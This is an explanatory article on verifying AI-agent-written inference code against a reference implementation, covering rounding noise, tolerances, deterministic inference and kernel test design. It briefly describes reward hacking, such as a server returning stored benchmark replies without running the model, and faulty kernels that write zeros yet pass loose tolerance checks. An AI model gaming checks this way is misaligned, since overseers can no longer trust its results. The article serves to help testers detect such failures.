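# Verifying Agent-Written Inference Code Against a Reference Implementation

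## What inference code does and why it is checked by comparison

Inference code runs a trained model to produce outputs. For a language model, it can be as small as a single kernel, which is a program that performs one operation, or several fused together, on a graphics processor (GPU). It can also be as large as a complete server that answers many users at once. For years, engineers wrote this code by hand. Now they also use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and revise it based on the results.

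Engineers usually decide whether to accept an agent's code by comparing it with a reference implementation, a simple, slow implementation of the same model whose outputs they treat as correct. The agent's version, called the candidate, must give matching outputs on a chosen set of inputs and run faster than some baseline.

### The path of a request

A request arrives at a server as text, with a few settings such as the maximum reply length. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. A chat server also adds marker tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins. If even one marker is missing, the model receives a different input, and the numbers computed from it change too.

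Next comes prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, usually in one pass or a few large chunks. Much of the later trouble with correctness comes from attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it. At every attention layer the code computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position t is a weighted sum of the values so far:

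o_t = Σ_{j ≤ t} w_tj · v_j, with w_tj proportional to exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights sum to one. The key and value at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so they stay valid as the reply grows. Servers therefore store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache is large. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, needs 128 KiB per token at 16-bit precision, or about 4 GiB for a 32,000-token prompt. Many servers also use prefix caching, which reuses the stored keys and values across requests that begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions.

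Prefill ends with a list of logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The server converts the logits z into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the temperature T is a setting that makes the choice more or less random, and draws the next token from them. Under greedy decoding it skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest logit. The gap between the highest and second-highest logit is the margin. If two tokens score 10.0 and 9.9, an error of 0.06 in each, in opposite directions, is enough to swap them.

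Decode produces the rest of the reply in a loop, one token at a time. The server runs the model on the token it has just chosen, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and chooses the next token from the new logits. The loop stops when the model produces its end-of-text token, the reply contains a stop string that the user specified, or the reply reaches the length limit. Two measures of speed for the user are time to first token (TTFT), which covers waiting and prefill, and time per output token (TPOT), the average time for each later token. For a reply of n tokens, TPOT is the time between the first token and the last, divided by n − 1.

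Most of a server's code exists to run this loop for many requests at once. *The Life of a Request Inside vLLM*, a walk-through of a widely used open-source engine, separates the model's job from the engine's. The model turns inputs and weights into logits, while the engine determines which requests run next, how to batch them and where their KV cache is stored. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* covers the main techniques. With continuous batching, new requests join the running batch as others finish. Paged attention keeps the KV cache in small blocks scattered through memory. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens, which the full model then checks together and accepts or rejects.

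None of these techniques is supposed to change what the model computes. They all move state around, though, and a request that reads the wrong state still gets an answer. *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li et al., 2026) describes caching for a model that combines attention layers with layers that keep a single running summary of the text so far instead of an entry per token. The server therefore has to save a copy of the summary exactly where the shared prefix ends, and a mistake there silently corrupts outputs. The paper's agents failed the accuracy check in each of the first six rounds while building this cache.

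### What agents write, and how often it works

Kernels are the smallest pieces of code that agents write. KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU-kernel generation, tests them in isolation, but agents also write them as part of larger jobs. For example, agents building a server for the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 added a fused kernel for its mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks.

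Patches to an existing engine are larger. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 tasks built from recent changes to SGLang, another open-source engine. One task is to make SGLang serve a mixture-of-experts version of the model Gemma 4. The known solutions change a median of 553 lines in seven files.

Most recently, agents have written whole servers. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of cooperating agents that wrote the Qwen3.5 server, and presents that system as the first to generate entire serving stacks. Human engineers have already heavily optimized serving for Llama-3.1-8B, and an agent-built server matched vLLM's token throughput on that model.

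Such results show what agents can do at their best. The most direct figure for everyday work comes from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 its agents succeeded without human intervention in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving. The estimate for monitoring training runs was 79%.

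The 25% is the share of inference tasks handed over by OpenAI's own researchers that succeeded without human intervention, not the share of agent-written inference code that is correct. The comparison between categories also doesn't control for difficulty. The success label is an estimate. In an earlier report of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of September 6, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for at least part of the November report, so the details may differ. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once, so the other 75% of inference tasks probably includes code that ended up working with some help.

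SWE-Serve reports a much higher figure under more controlled conditions. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 75% of its tasks on an average attempt, also without human help. Each task had written instructions, a solution known to exist, and hidden tests that defined success. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. By either figure, faulty candidates are common enough to make the acceptance check necessary.

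### The parts of a verification set-up

In VibeServe, the reference is typically a model from Hugging Face Transformers, an open-source library of model implementations. Kamahori and colleagues assume this reference is accurate but slow. The candidate normally runs the same weights. Both receive the same test inputs, which are arrays of numbers for a kernel, prompts for a model, or a timed stream of overlapping requests for a server.

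A program called a harness runs the candidate on these inputs and scores it. One of its two jobs is to check correctness by comparing the candidate's outputs with the reference's. It can compare the arrays inside the model, the logits, the chosen tokens or the finished answers. If the two implementations generate text freely, one early difference means that they predict later tokens from different preceding text, so those tokens are no longer comparable. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding both implementations the same fixed text and comparing their predictions at each position.

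The check usually can't require exact equality, because computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A fast kernel adds its numbers in a different order from a slow one, so its results differ slightly without being wrong. The differences between correct implementations are called the noise floor. The tolerance, which is the largest difference from the reference that the check accepts, must be larger than the noise floor.

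The harness also measures speed, as latency (TTFT and TPOT) or as throughput, the number of tokens or requests completed per second. An acceptance rule combines the correctness and speed results. Under the common rule, a candidate must pass the correctness check to receive any credit, and is then scored on speed.

Any such rule makes two kinds of mistake. A false accept passes a faulty candidate, and a false reject fails a sound one. How much a pass is worth depends on both rates and also on how many candidates were faulty to begin with. If a fraction f of candidates is faulty, the check passes a share α of the faulty ones and fails a share β of the sound ones, then the faulty share among accepted candidates is

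fα / (fα + (1 − f)(1 − β)).

If 75% of candidates are faulty, and the check rejects 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, then 24% of the candidates it accepts are still faulty.

### Differential testing and its limits

Software testers call this kind of comparison differential testing. They run two implementations of the same function on the same inputs and treat a difference in output as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Compiler developers, for example, build one program with several compilers and compare the output of the resulting programs. The method is useful when nobody can write down the correct output in advance. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct.

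The oracle problem is severe for language models. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so no one can work out the right logits by hand. Reading the replies is a weak substitute, since a model with a slightly damaged cache may still write fluent English. Checking whether the replies are true does not help either. If the model's weights produce a wrong answer in arithmetic, correct inference code reproduces it, and code that gives the right answer may have a bug. Inference code is correct when it is faithful to the model, and in practice the reference defines the model's behavior.

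Comparing two implementations only shows whether they agree on the inputs tested. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 ten-token prompts, which is too many to test. But a tester can use a sample to bound the failure rate. If they draw n prompts independently from the traffic the server will face and find no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 prompts the bound is 1%, so a service with a million requests a day could pass this test and still return 10,000 bad answers daily.

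Even this bound assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. A server's input includes the prompt, the other requests in the batch, what the cache already holds and whether memory is running short. A harness that sends 300 prompts one after another tests them all under a single combination of batch, cache and memory conditions.

The reference can also be wrong. Suppose it adds the start-of-text marker twice. An agent that models its code on the reference will probably copy the bug, and the two implementations will then agree on wrong outputs. An agent that works from the model's published description may handle the marker correctly, and the check will then reject its code. If that agent keeps revising until the check passes, it will most likely reproduce the bug. The check also misses bugs in a library that both implementations call, because those bugs affect both equally.

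### Why the work looks easy to verify

Inference code still seems better suited to automatic checking than most software. Kamahori and colleagues argue that serving can be the first domain in which agents generate useful systems end to end, because specialized servers are widely needed, the objective is concrete and numeric, and correctness can be checked against a reference. Few programming tasks have that combination. For example, a web page has no slow version that is correct by definition, and a request to make code more readable has no numeric measure of success.

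The argument holds best for a kernel, where the reference computes exactly what the candidate must compute. It weakens as the code grows. A Transformers model determines which logits follow a prompt, but not what should happen when a user disconnects halfway, when one of two requests sharing a prefix is cancelled, or when the cache fills up. Somebody has to write those requirements down separately, and comparing logits will not reveal that they are missing.

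For 19 of Williams and colleagues' tasks, the hidden tests include end-to-end tests, which start the server with a real model and send it requests through its public interfaces. Without these tests, 69.4% of patches passed, compared with 45.9% when they were included. About a third of the patches that passed the other tests therefore failed the end-to-end tests. On the Gemma 4 task, 16 of 33 patches passed every other test but could not serve the model correctly.

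Removing any tests raises the pass rate, but on the 12 benchmark tasks that allowed a matched comparison, removing end-to-end tests let through twice as many additional patches as removing the same number and type of other tests. The other tests in this experiment were ordinary functional and regression tests, so the result does not directly measure how often a comparison with a reference model fails. It does show that the parts of the code can work correctly when the server as a whole does not. Because end-to-end tests, like any tests, check only a sample of behavior, 45.9% is an upper estimate of the share of patches that were fully sound, provided the tests did not reject good ones.

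A speedup depends on the workload and the baseline. The prefix-caching server that took six failed rounds ended up 3.45 times as fast as vLLM on requests that all shared a 32,000-token opening. That advantage largely disappears for users whose prompts have nothing in common. A numeric target also encourages reward hacking, which is scoring well on a test in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a server could store the benchmark's replies and return them without running the model. It would be extremely fast and would match the reference on every stored prompt.

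Kamahori and colleagues call full verification of a serving system's accuracy an open problem and treat a checking script supplied by the user as the source of truth. In an account of the project for a general audience, they conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing specialized systems to defining what counts as correct and fast. The user who supplies the script starts that work by choosing a reference and deciding how far a candidate may deviate from it.

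## Choosing the reference and deciding how close outputs must be

Before any test runs, the tester has to fix exactly what counts as the reference. The name of a model is not enough, because its outputs also depend on:

- the checkpoint, which is the file of trained weights;
- the precision, meaning the number format of the weights and of the arithmetic;
- the versions of the model library and of the GPU software beneath it;
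- the tokenizer files;
- the chat template, which places the marker tokens around each speaker's turn.

Differences in the tokenizer or template can change the model's input. *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes repairing one field in a model's tokenizer files. An alternative was to copy the files from another repository of the same model, but those differed in several other settings and would have changed the tokens that the model received. A harness can avoid such mix-ups by storing the token IDs of every test prompt and feeding those to both implementations. The tokenizer and template then need a separate test.

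The agent should not be able to change the reference either. Kamahori and colleagues mount the reference and the checking script read-only in the workspace where their agents write code.

### When the reference is wrong

A frozen reference can still contain a bug. In September 2025, DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, with demo code for running it. A small module called the indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the k highest-scoring ones. Both use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its vectors. The main attention should pair neighboring numbers (the first with the second, the third with the fourth), while the indexer should pair each number in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. The demo code used the neighboring layout for both, so the indexer ranked tokens wrongly.

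Engineers at Baidu ran into the problem when they deployed the model in October. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance*, the model passed 12.5% of a retrieval test with 128K-token prompts, compared with 81.25% for its predecessor. Adjusting the settings and switching between SGLang and vLLM did not help. A fix of about a dozen lines raised the pass rate to 100%. DeepSeek announced the correction on November 17, seven weeks after the release. Until then, anyone who used the demo code as a reference was checking their work against code that contained the bug.

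The second engine probably failed to expose the fault because neither engine's version was independent of DeepSeek's code. vLLM (2025) supported the model from its release day with kernels from DeepGEMM and FlashMLA, the libraries where DeepSeek had published its kernels. Baidu later contributed the RoPE fix to SGLang. A second implementation is a useful check only if its author worked from a description of the model rather than the first implementation's code. The bug was found by comparing benchmark scores with those of an older model. That comparison needed long prompts, because the indexer keeps every token when a prompt has k tokens or fewer, so a wrong ranking has no effect.

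A reference can also be wrong because of its own rounding error, which a run in higher precision can reveal. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tested kernels from open-source libraries against PyTorch references in bf16, a 16-bit number format. For one output of a normalization kernel, the reference gave 0.0018158 and the kernel gave 0.00146484. A run in float64 (64-bit) gave 0.00146491, so the kernel was almost exactly right and the reference was 24% off. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected about a quarter of the correct runs Shi tried from one library, often because of rounding error in the reference.

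Higher precision does not help with errors of logic. DeepSeek's demo code would have rotated the wrong pairs in float64 too.

### Five standards of equality

With the reference settled, the tester decides what "matching" means. Five standards are in common use, from the strictest to the loosest.

| Standard | The candidate passes if | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | every output number agrees to the last binary digit | scheduling and caching, if the kernels allow it |
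| Numbers within a tolerance | each number lies close enough to the reference's | kernel fusion and other rewritten kernels |
| Identical greedy tokens | both implementations choose the same tokens, near-ties aside | speculative decoding with greedy decoding |
| Same output distribution | both produce each possible reply equally often | speculative decoding with random sampling |
| Same task accuracy | benchmark scores agree within sampling error | quantization |

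Scheduling and caching rearrange the computation without changing the mathematics, so the tester can apply the strictest matching standard to them. Whether that standard can realistically require bit-identical outputs depends on the kernels.

Kernel fusion changes the arithmetic. Two separate kernels round an intermediate result to 16 bits when storing it, while a fused kernel can keep it at higher precision. The fused kernel's output then differs from the reference because it is more accurate. Shi distinguishes between accuracy mode, where the standard is the intended mathematics, and parity mode, where the standard includes the trusted implementation's rounding steps. One kernel in the Liger-Kernel library passed Shi's accuracy check and was more accurate than the Hugging Face version of the same operation, but its maintainers changed it to match the Hugging Face rounding. Both goals are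 legitimate, but the tester has to choose one before they can interpret a failure.

In speculative decoding, the full model still determines every token, so greedy output should stay the same. A token can change when the top candidates are nearly tied, because the model checks several tokens in one pass and adds its numbers in a different order. With random sampling, the engine also uses its random numbers differently, so the same seed gives a different reply even if the server is equally correct, and only the distributions of replies can be compared.

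Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, which deliberately changes them. The 4-bit formats that Shi describes can hold only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale that a block of numbers shares. A scaled weight of 2.4 is rounded to 2. The quantized model's outputs therefore won't match the 16-bit model's within a tight tolerance, and it makes more sense to check whether the model still does its tasks as well. If the agent's job is only to write a faster kernel for a model that is already quantized, the reference should use the same quantized weights, and the outputs should again be compared within a tolerance. Otherwise the much larger quantization error could mask a bug in the kernel.

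Whether a working engine passes can depend on the standard chosen. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 1,319 school math problems of GSM8K through SGLang at three levels of load, using greedy decoding and the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, each time. The text of the reply changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A test for identical text would have rejected this working engine on 60% of the problems, while a test for accuracy would have missed the 33 changed answers almost entirely. An accuracy test could also miss a bug that corrected about as many answers as it broke.

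### Rounding and the order of addition

Correct programs disagree because they round at different moments. The format bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last binary digit is zero, which here is 256. Hence

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

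256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

The true sum is 258, but the program that returns 256 has no bug.

Most kernels keep their running sums in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, and round to bf16 only when they store the result. The order of addition then shifts the sum far less. But if the sum lies close to the midpoint between two bf16 values, that shift can change which of the two the kernel stores. Neighboring bf16 values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, and that difference carries into the next layer's input.

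The relative error grows when large terms cancel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) includes an example that adds four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the additions produce 102 different results.

### Why one prompt gets different answers under different load

Thinking Machines Lab argues that language-model inference kernels almost never have GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the unpredictable order of these additions, a common explanation for varying outputs, is not the cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

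Repeatability is a useful check that needs neither a tolerance nor a reference. The tester runs the candidate twice on identical input and compares the output bits. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), 126 of 2,638 kernels gave different outputs across repeats. Such a kernel may only be adding numbers in the order they arrive, but it may also be reading memory before another thread has finished writing it.

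Batch size varies on a busy server, and it affects the order of addition. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *CoRun* with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processors. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between the processors so that neither sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. For the row 256, 0, 1, 1, with every step in bf16, the first order gives 258 and the second gives 256.

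Similarly, a correct prefix cache can return slightly different numbers from a full recomputation. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The kernel needs three blocks plus two if it handles the cached and new tokens separately, but only four if it handles all 128 together.

The number of GPUs can also change a model's outputs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU multiplies its own slice of a matrix, and for some layers the server adds the partial results together. Using more GPUs creates more partial sums and changes the order in which they are added. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the model Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition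 math problems, varied by more than 4%.

To see how these differences affect output, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The server returned 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

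### What identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies by default and 55 seconds with the new kernels, which an improvement to attention cut to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduces a deterministic mode for SGLang, built on this work and added in the same month. vLLM has also added one.

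In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% when the server processed a fixed set of requests. They also point out that a single request requiring deterministic output can slow down the whole batch, because every request in it must then use the slower kernels. In a batch of 11, one such request reduced throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415.

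Their alternative borrows from speculative decoding. The server generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch and regenerates the rest. It also overwrites the KV cache with the recomputed values, because the cached values can differ even when the tokens match. The server does this extra work only for requests that require deterministic output. Throughput in the 11-request test was 911 tokens per second.

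Others have reduced the slowdown by controlling the batch. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad every decode batch to one fixed size. One decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a related method increased vLLM's latency by 5.4% to 6.9%, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

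Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but results can still vary because the engine selects a kernel and its settings based on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance for a given type of traffic. Its time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engines. The built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The widest gaps come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, but in two comparisons at loads each system could sustain, the built-in modes took at least twice as long as Detent.

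The slowdown from deterministic mode matters less for testing than for serving, because the mode only has to run during the test. With it on, a request should produce the same bits whether it runs alone or batched with others, and whether the cache is cold or warm. Any difference points to a bug in scheduling or caching, so the test doesn't need a tolerance. However, the test may then use different kernels from the ones that serve users. Methods with a smaller slowdown ease this problem, since an operator can leave them on in production.

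None of them makes a candidate match a separate reference bit for bit. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or tensor-parallel size. Some quantization schemes break it even on a single machine. Xin and colleagues note that certain 8-bit formats use one scale for the whole batch, so another user's request can change how the server rounds yours. Requiring identical bits is therefore mainly useful for comparing a candidate with itself.

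### Measuring the noise floor

For comparisons with the reference, the tester has to measure the noise floor. The most direct way is to compare the reference with itself:

1. Run the reference on the test prompts, one at a time, with teacher forcing, and save the logits.
2. Repeat the run without changing anything. If the bits differ, find out why before going on.
3. Change one condition at a time, such as the batch size, the other requests in the batch, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU. Record how much the logits move at each position.
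4. Run the reference in fp32 or float64 and record how far the normal run lies from it.
5. Set the tolerance a little above the differences found in steps 3 and 4, before testing the candidate.

Step 3 should include only conditions that will differ between the reference run and the candidate run. If both will run on the same type of GPU, including differences between GPU types needlessly loosens the tolerance. A simple reference may lack features such as prefix caching. For those features, the tester can use an established engine instead, as long as they treat the result as an estimate.

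Xin and colleagues' invariance test is a good template for the third step. It has 26 parts. Two repeat the same batch, 14 change the other requests, four move the request to another place in the batch, and six change how much of the prompt comes from the prefix cache. Each part compares, bit for bit, the log-probabilities of the first 16 output tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). With standard settings, SGLang produced different bits in nine parts for Llama-3.1-70B and in five for Qwen3-30B-A3B. To set a tolerance, the tester would also record the size of each change.

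*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest self-comparison of this kind among the studies here. It covers four models under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of math problems, greedy replies diverged on over 90% of the problems in bf16 but only 2.2% in fp32, so the noise floor depends heavily on precision. If a candidate can run in fp32, testing it there first makes logic errors easier to spot because little rounding noise hides them. Full fp32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, and it may bypass the 16-bit kernels, so those kernels still need their own test.

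Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, shows that measured tolerances can help detect more faulty runs. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel against a float64 reference, then set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. With these tolerances, the share of faulty runs detected across seven kernels with known bugs rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while the number of correct runs rejected rose from zero to 20 out of 1,882. One hand-picked tolerance, for an attention kernel, had been 2,184 times looser than the measured one. However, all the data came from a single GPU model, and Sarkar did not check the tolerances on fresh runs, so the rate of false rejects could be higher on other GPUs or new runs.

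A noise floor also holds only for inputs like those used to measure it. For one of the normalization kernels that Shi studied, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125, 20 times as much, on rows of near-zero numbers. A single tolerance would either reject correct results on the near-zero rows or miss bugs on the ordinary inputs. It is better to measure the noise floor and set a tolerance separately for each kind of input.

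The tester should set the tolerance before seeing the candidate's results, because a failing test creates pressure to loosen it. Shi went through the history of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Some of those changes were surely justified. If the tester keeps the measurements used to set the tolerance, a reviewer can repeat them to check whether the noise floor has changed or the candidate is wrong.

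## Testing kernels and layers by comparing numbers

A kernel is the easiest piece of inference code to compare with a reference, because both versions take the same arrays and return arrays of the same shape. Most harnesses use PyTorch's allclose function, which accepts an output if every element satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance. The relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance that grows with the reference value. With both set to 0.01, an element whose correct value is 5 may be off by 0.06, while one whose correct value is 0.001 may be off by just over 0.01, about ten times the correct value.

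The kernel-writing benchmark *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made this check a common standard. In each of its 250 tasks, a language model must write a faster replacement for a piece of PyTorch code. The harness runs both versions on five random inputs, all in the one shape and number format that the task prescribes, and compares the outputs. Both tolerances were originally 0.01. The current check uses 0.0001 for fp32 and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit formats.

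### How a wrong kernel passes

Suppose a kernel should return the mean of a million numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. That mean has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, so a kernel that ignores its input and always returns zero is off by about 0.001. With an atol of 0.01, it fails only if the correct mean is at least about ten standard deviations from zero, so it passes on all five inputs. With an atol of 0.0001, it would pass on any one input about 8% of the time, and on all five about three times in a million.

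A tighter tolerance doesn't help if the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) describes such a case in KernelBench's softmax task. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row.

The rows in this task hold 393,216 scores between 0 and 1. Each exponential in the softmax lies between 1 and e, so the sum is at least 393,216 and no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. A kernel that writes zeros everywhere therefore passes at a tolerance of 0.0001. A kernel that skipped half of the output positions also passed, as did one that stored every value one place too far to the right. At this tolerance, zeros pass for any row of such scores longer than about 27,000.

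This happened on a version of the benchmark that its developers had already repaired. The evaluation organization METR had filtered out 43 tasks, some because their outputs were too small for the tolerance and others because their output was the same for every input. For example, the mean of a softmax row of length n is always 1/n. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* patched or replaced many of these tasks. The update also enlarged many inputs so that kernels would run long enough to time accurately, but lengthening a softmax row makes its outputs smaller.

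A tester can find tasks with weak checks in advance by running each check on two incorrect kernels, one that returns zeros and one that returns the reference's output shifted by one position. If either passes, the check needs different inputs or a tolerance scaled to the outputs.

### Inputs that expose common bugs

Many bugs appear only at certain shapes. GPU kernels process data in blocks of fixed size, and a row whose length isn't a multiple of the block size leaves empty places in the last block. A softmax kernel must fill those places with −∞, because exp(−∞) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a kernel that fills them with 0 instead, so each empty place adds exp(0) = 1. Given three scores of 0 in a block of four, such a kernel returns 1/4 for each instead of 1/3. Sarkar's kernel passed all ten tests at regular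 sizes but failed six of ten at boundary sizes. The test inputs should therefore include a length of one, lengths just below and above a multiple of the block size, and the longest context that the server accepts.

Generated kernels can also fail at shapes taken from real workloads. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, a trace-driven benchmark from 2026, tests kernels written by six models. The kernels passed at every shape for the nine easiest operations. On average, they passed at 45.2% of shapes for attention and 22.2% for a fused mixture-of-experts layer in an 8-bit format.

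The size of the input values also matters. Standard-normal inputs rarely exceed 5 in magnitude, so a softmax kernel that computes exp(x) directly works on them, but in fp32 it overflows once a score reaches 89. Correct kernels avoid this by subtracting the row's largest score first. KernelBench now offers inputs from several other distributions, but standard-normal remains the default. The tester should add all-zero inputs and values around 10^6 and 10^−6.

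Another test uses infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0. For example, a kernel might compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as "x if x > 0, otherwise 0". This kernel returns 0 for NaN because NaN > 0 is false, but PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. The tester puts NaN and both infinities at known positions in the input and requires the candidate to return them exactly where the reference does, with the same signs on the infinities.

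Summing many positive numbers can reveal low-precision accumulation. The 16-bit format fp16 has 11 significant binary digits, so it can't represent 2,049. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in fp16 reaches 2,048 and stays there, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that keeps its running total in fp32 returns 4,096. With random values of both signs, much of the sum cancels, so the error is far smaller.

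The repeatability check exposes many race conditions, in which the result depends on which thread finishes first. Detecting a race that gives the same result each time requires a race detector. NVIDIA's Racecheck flagged a softmax kernel that had passed KernelBench's tests despite lacking a synchronization barrier. Martínez and Sorensen also saw it report races in NVIDIA's own optimized matrix-multiplication kernels, though these reports may be false alarms. Racecheck covers only shared memory, the small, fast memory that a group of threads shares, so it misses races in the GPU's main memory.

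Repeated runs can also reveal reads of stray or uninitialized memory. Wafer, a company that evaluates AI-written kernels, describes one that requested more shared memory than the GPU allows and then read whatever was in memory beyond the limit. That data changed between runs, so a bitwise comparison caught the bug. Clearing cached GPU memory between runs makes the same leftover data less likely to hide the problem. To catch outputs that the kernel never writes, the tester can fill the output memory with NaN before each run, so that any position the kernel skips still holds NaN. This would have exposed the softmax kernel that wrote only half of its output.

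Finally, the harness should call the kernel more than once with different inputs, and keep the earlier outputs. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes a kernel that was correct on its first call and wrong on the next two. A kernel may also return the same block of memory on every call, so that the second result overwrites the first. The harness detects this only if it checks the first output again after the second call.

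### From kernels to layers

A layer runs several kernels in sequence, so an error in one carries into the next. To isolate errors, the tester can record every layer's input and output while the reference runs real prompts, then feed each recorded input to the candidate's version of that layer and compare the outputs. An early error can't spread to later layers, so the results show which layer is wrong. Recorded inputs also have realistic values. A few activations in a language model are often hundreds of times larger than the rest, and standard-normal inputs never reproduce this.

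The tester then runs the layers in sequence to see how errors build up. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports the largest logit error for several models its system compiled. In fp32, the error was 0.0000004 for a three-layer test model and 0.00004 for the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M. In bf16, it was 0.03 for a 16-layer model. The models also differ in size and weights, so depth alone may not explain the gap between the two fp32 results. Still, a tolerance that suits one layer may be wrong for the whole model, so the tester should measure the noise floor at both levels.

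### What audits of accepted kernels found

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha applied tests like these to kernels that an earlier harness had accepted. From a public collection of 8,920 AI-written kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language, they selected 3,134 that perform operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax and normalization. They kept those with a recorded speedup, which they took as evidence of acceptance because the collection has no separate record of correctness. After removing kernels they could not test or compile, they had 2,638.

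Their verifier has twelve tests, which they call gates. Each compares the candidate with a high-precision reference or checks a property that a correct kernel should have. Each percentage below covers only the kernels to which that gate applied.

| A kernel passes the gate if it | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|
| returns NaN and infinities where the reference does | 34.2% |
| is correct on random, zero, very large, very small and long inputs | 23.6% |
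| is correct at other shapes | 18.1% |
| keeps an fp32 running total for fp16 inputs | 13.8% |
| stays within a calculated rounding bound when sums change order | 13.7% |
| is correct in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 11.3% |
| treats subnormals, the tiniest numbers in a format, as the reference does | 9.3% |
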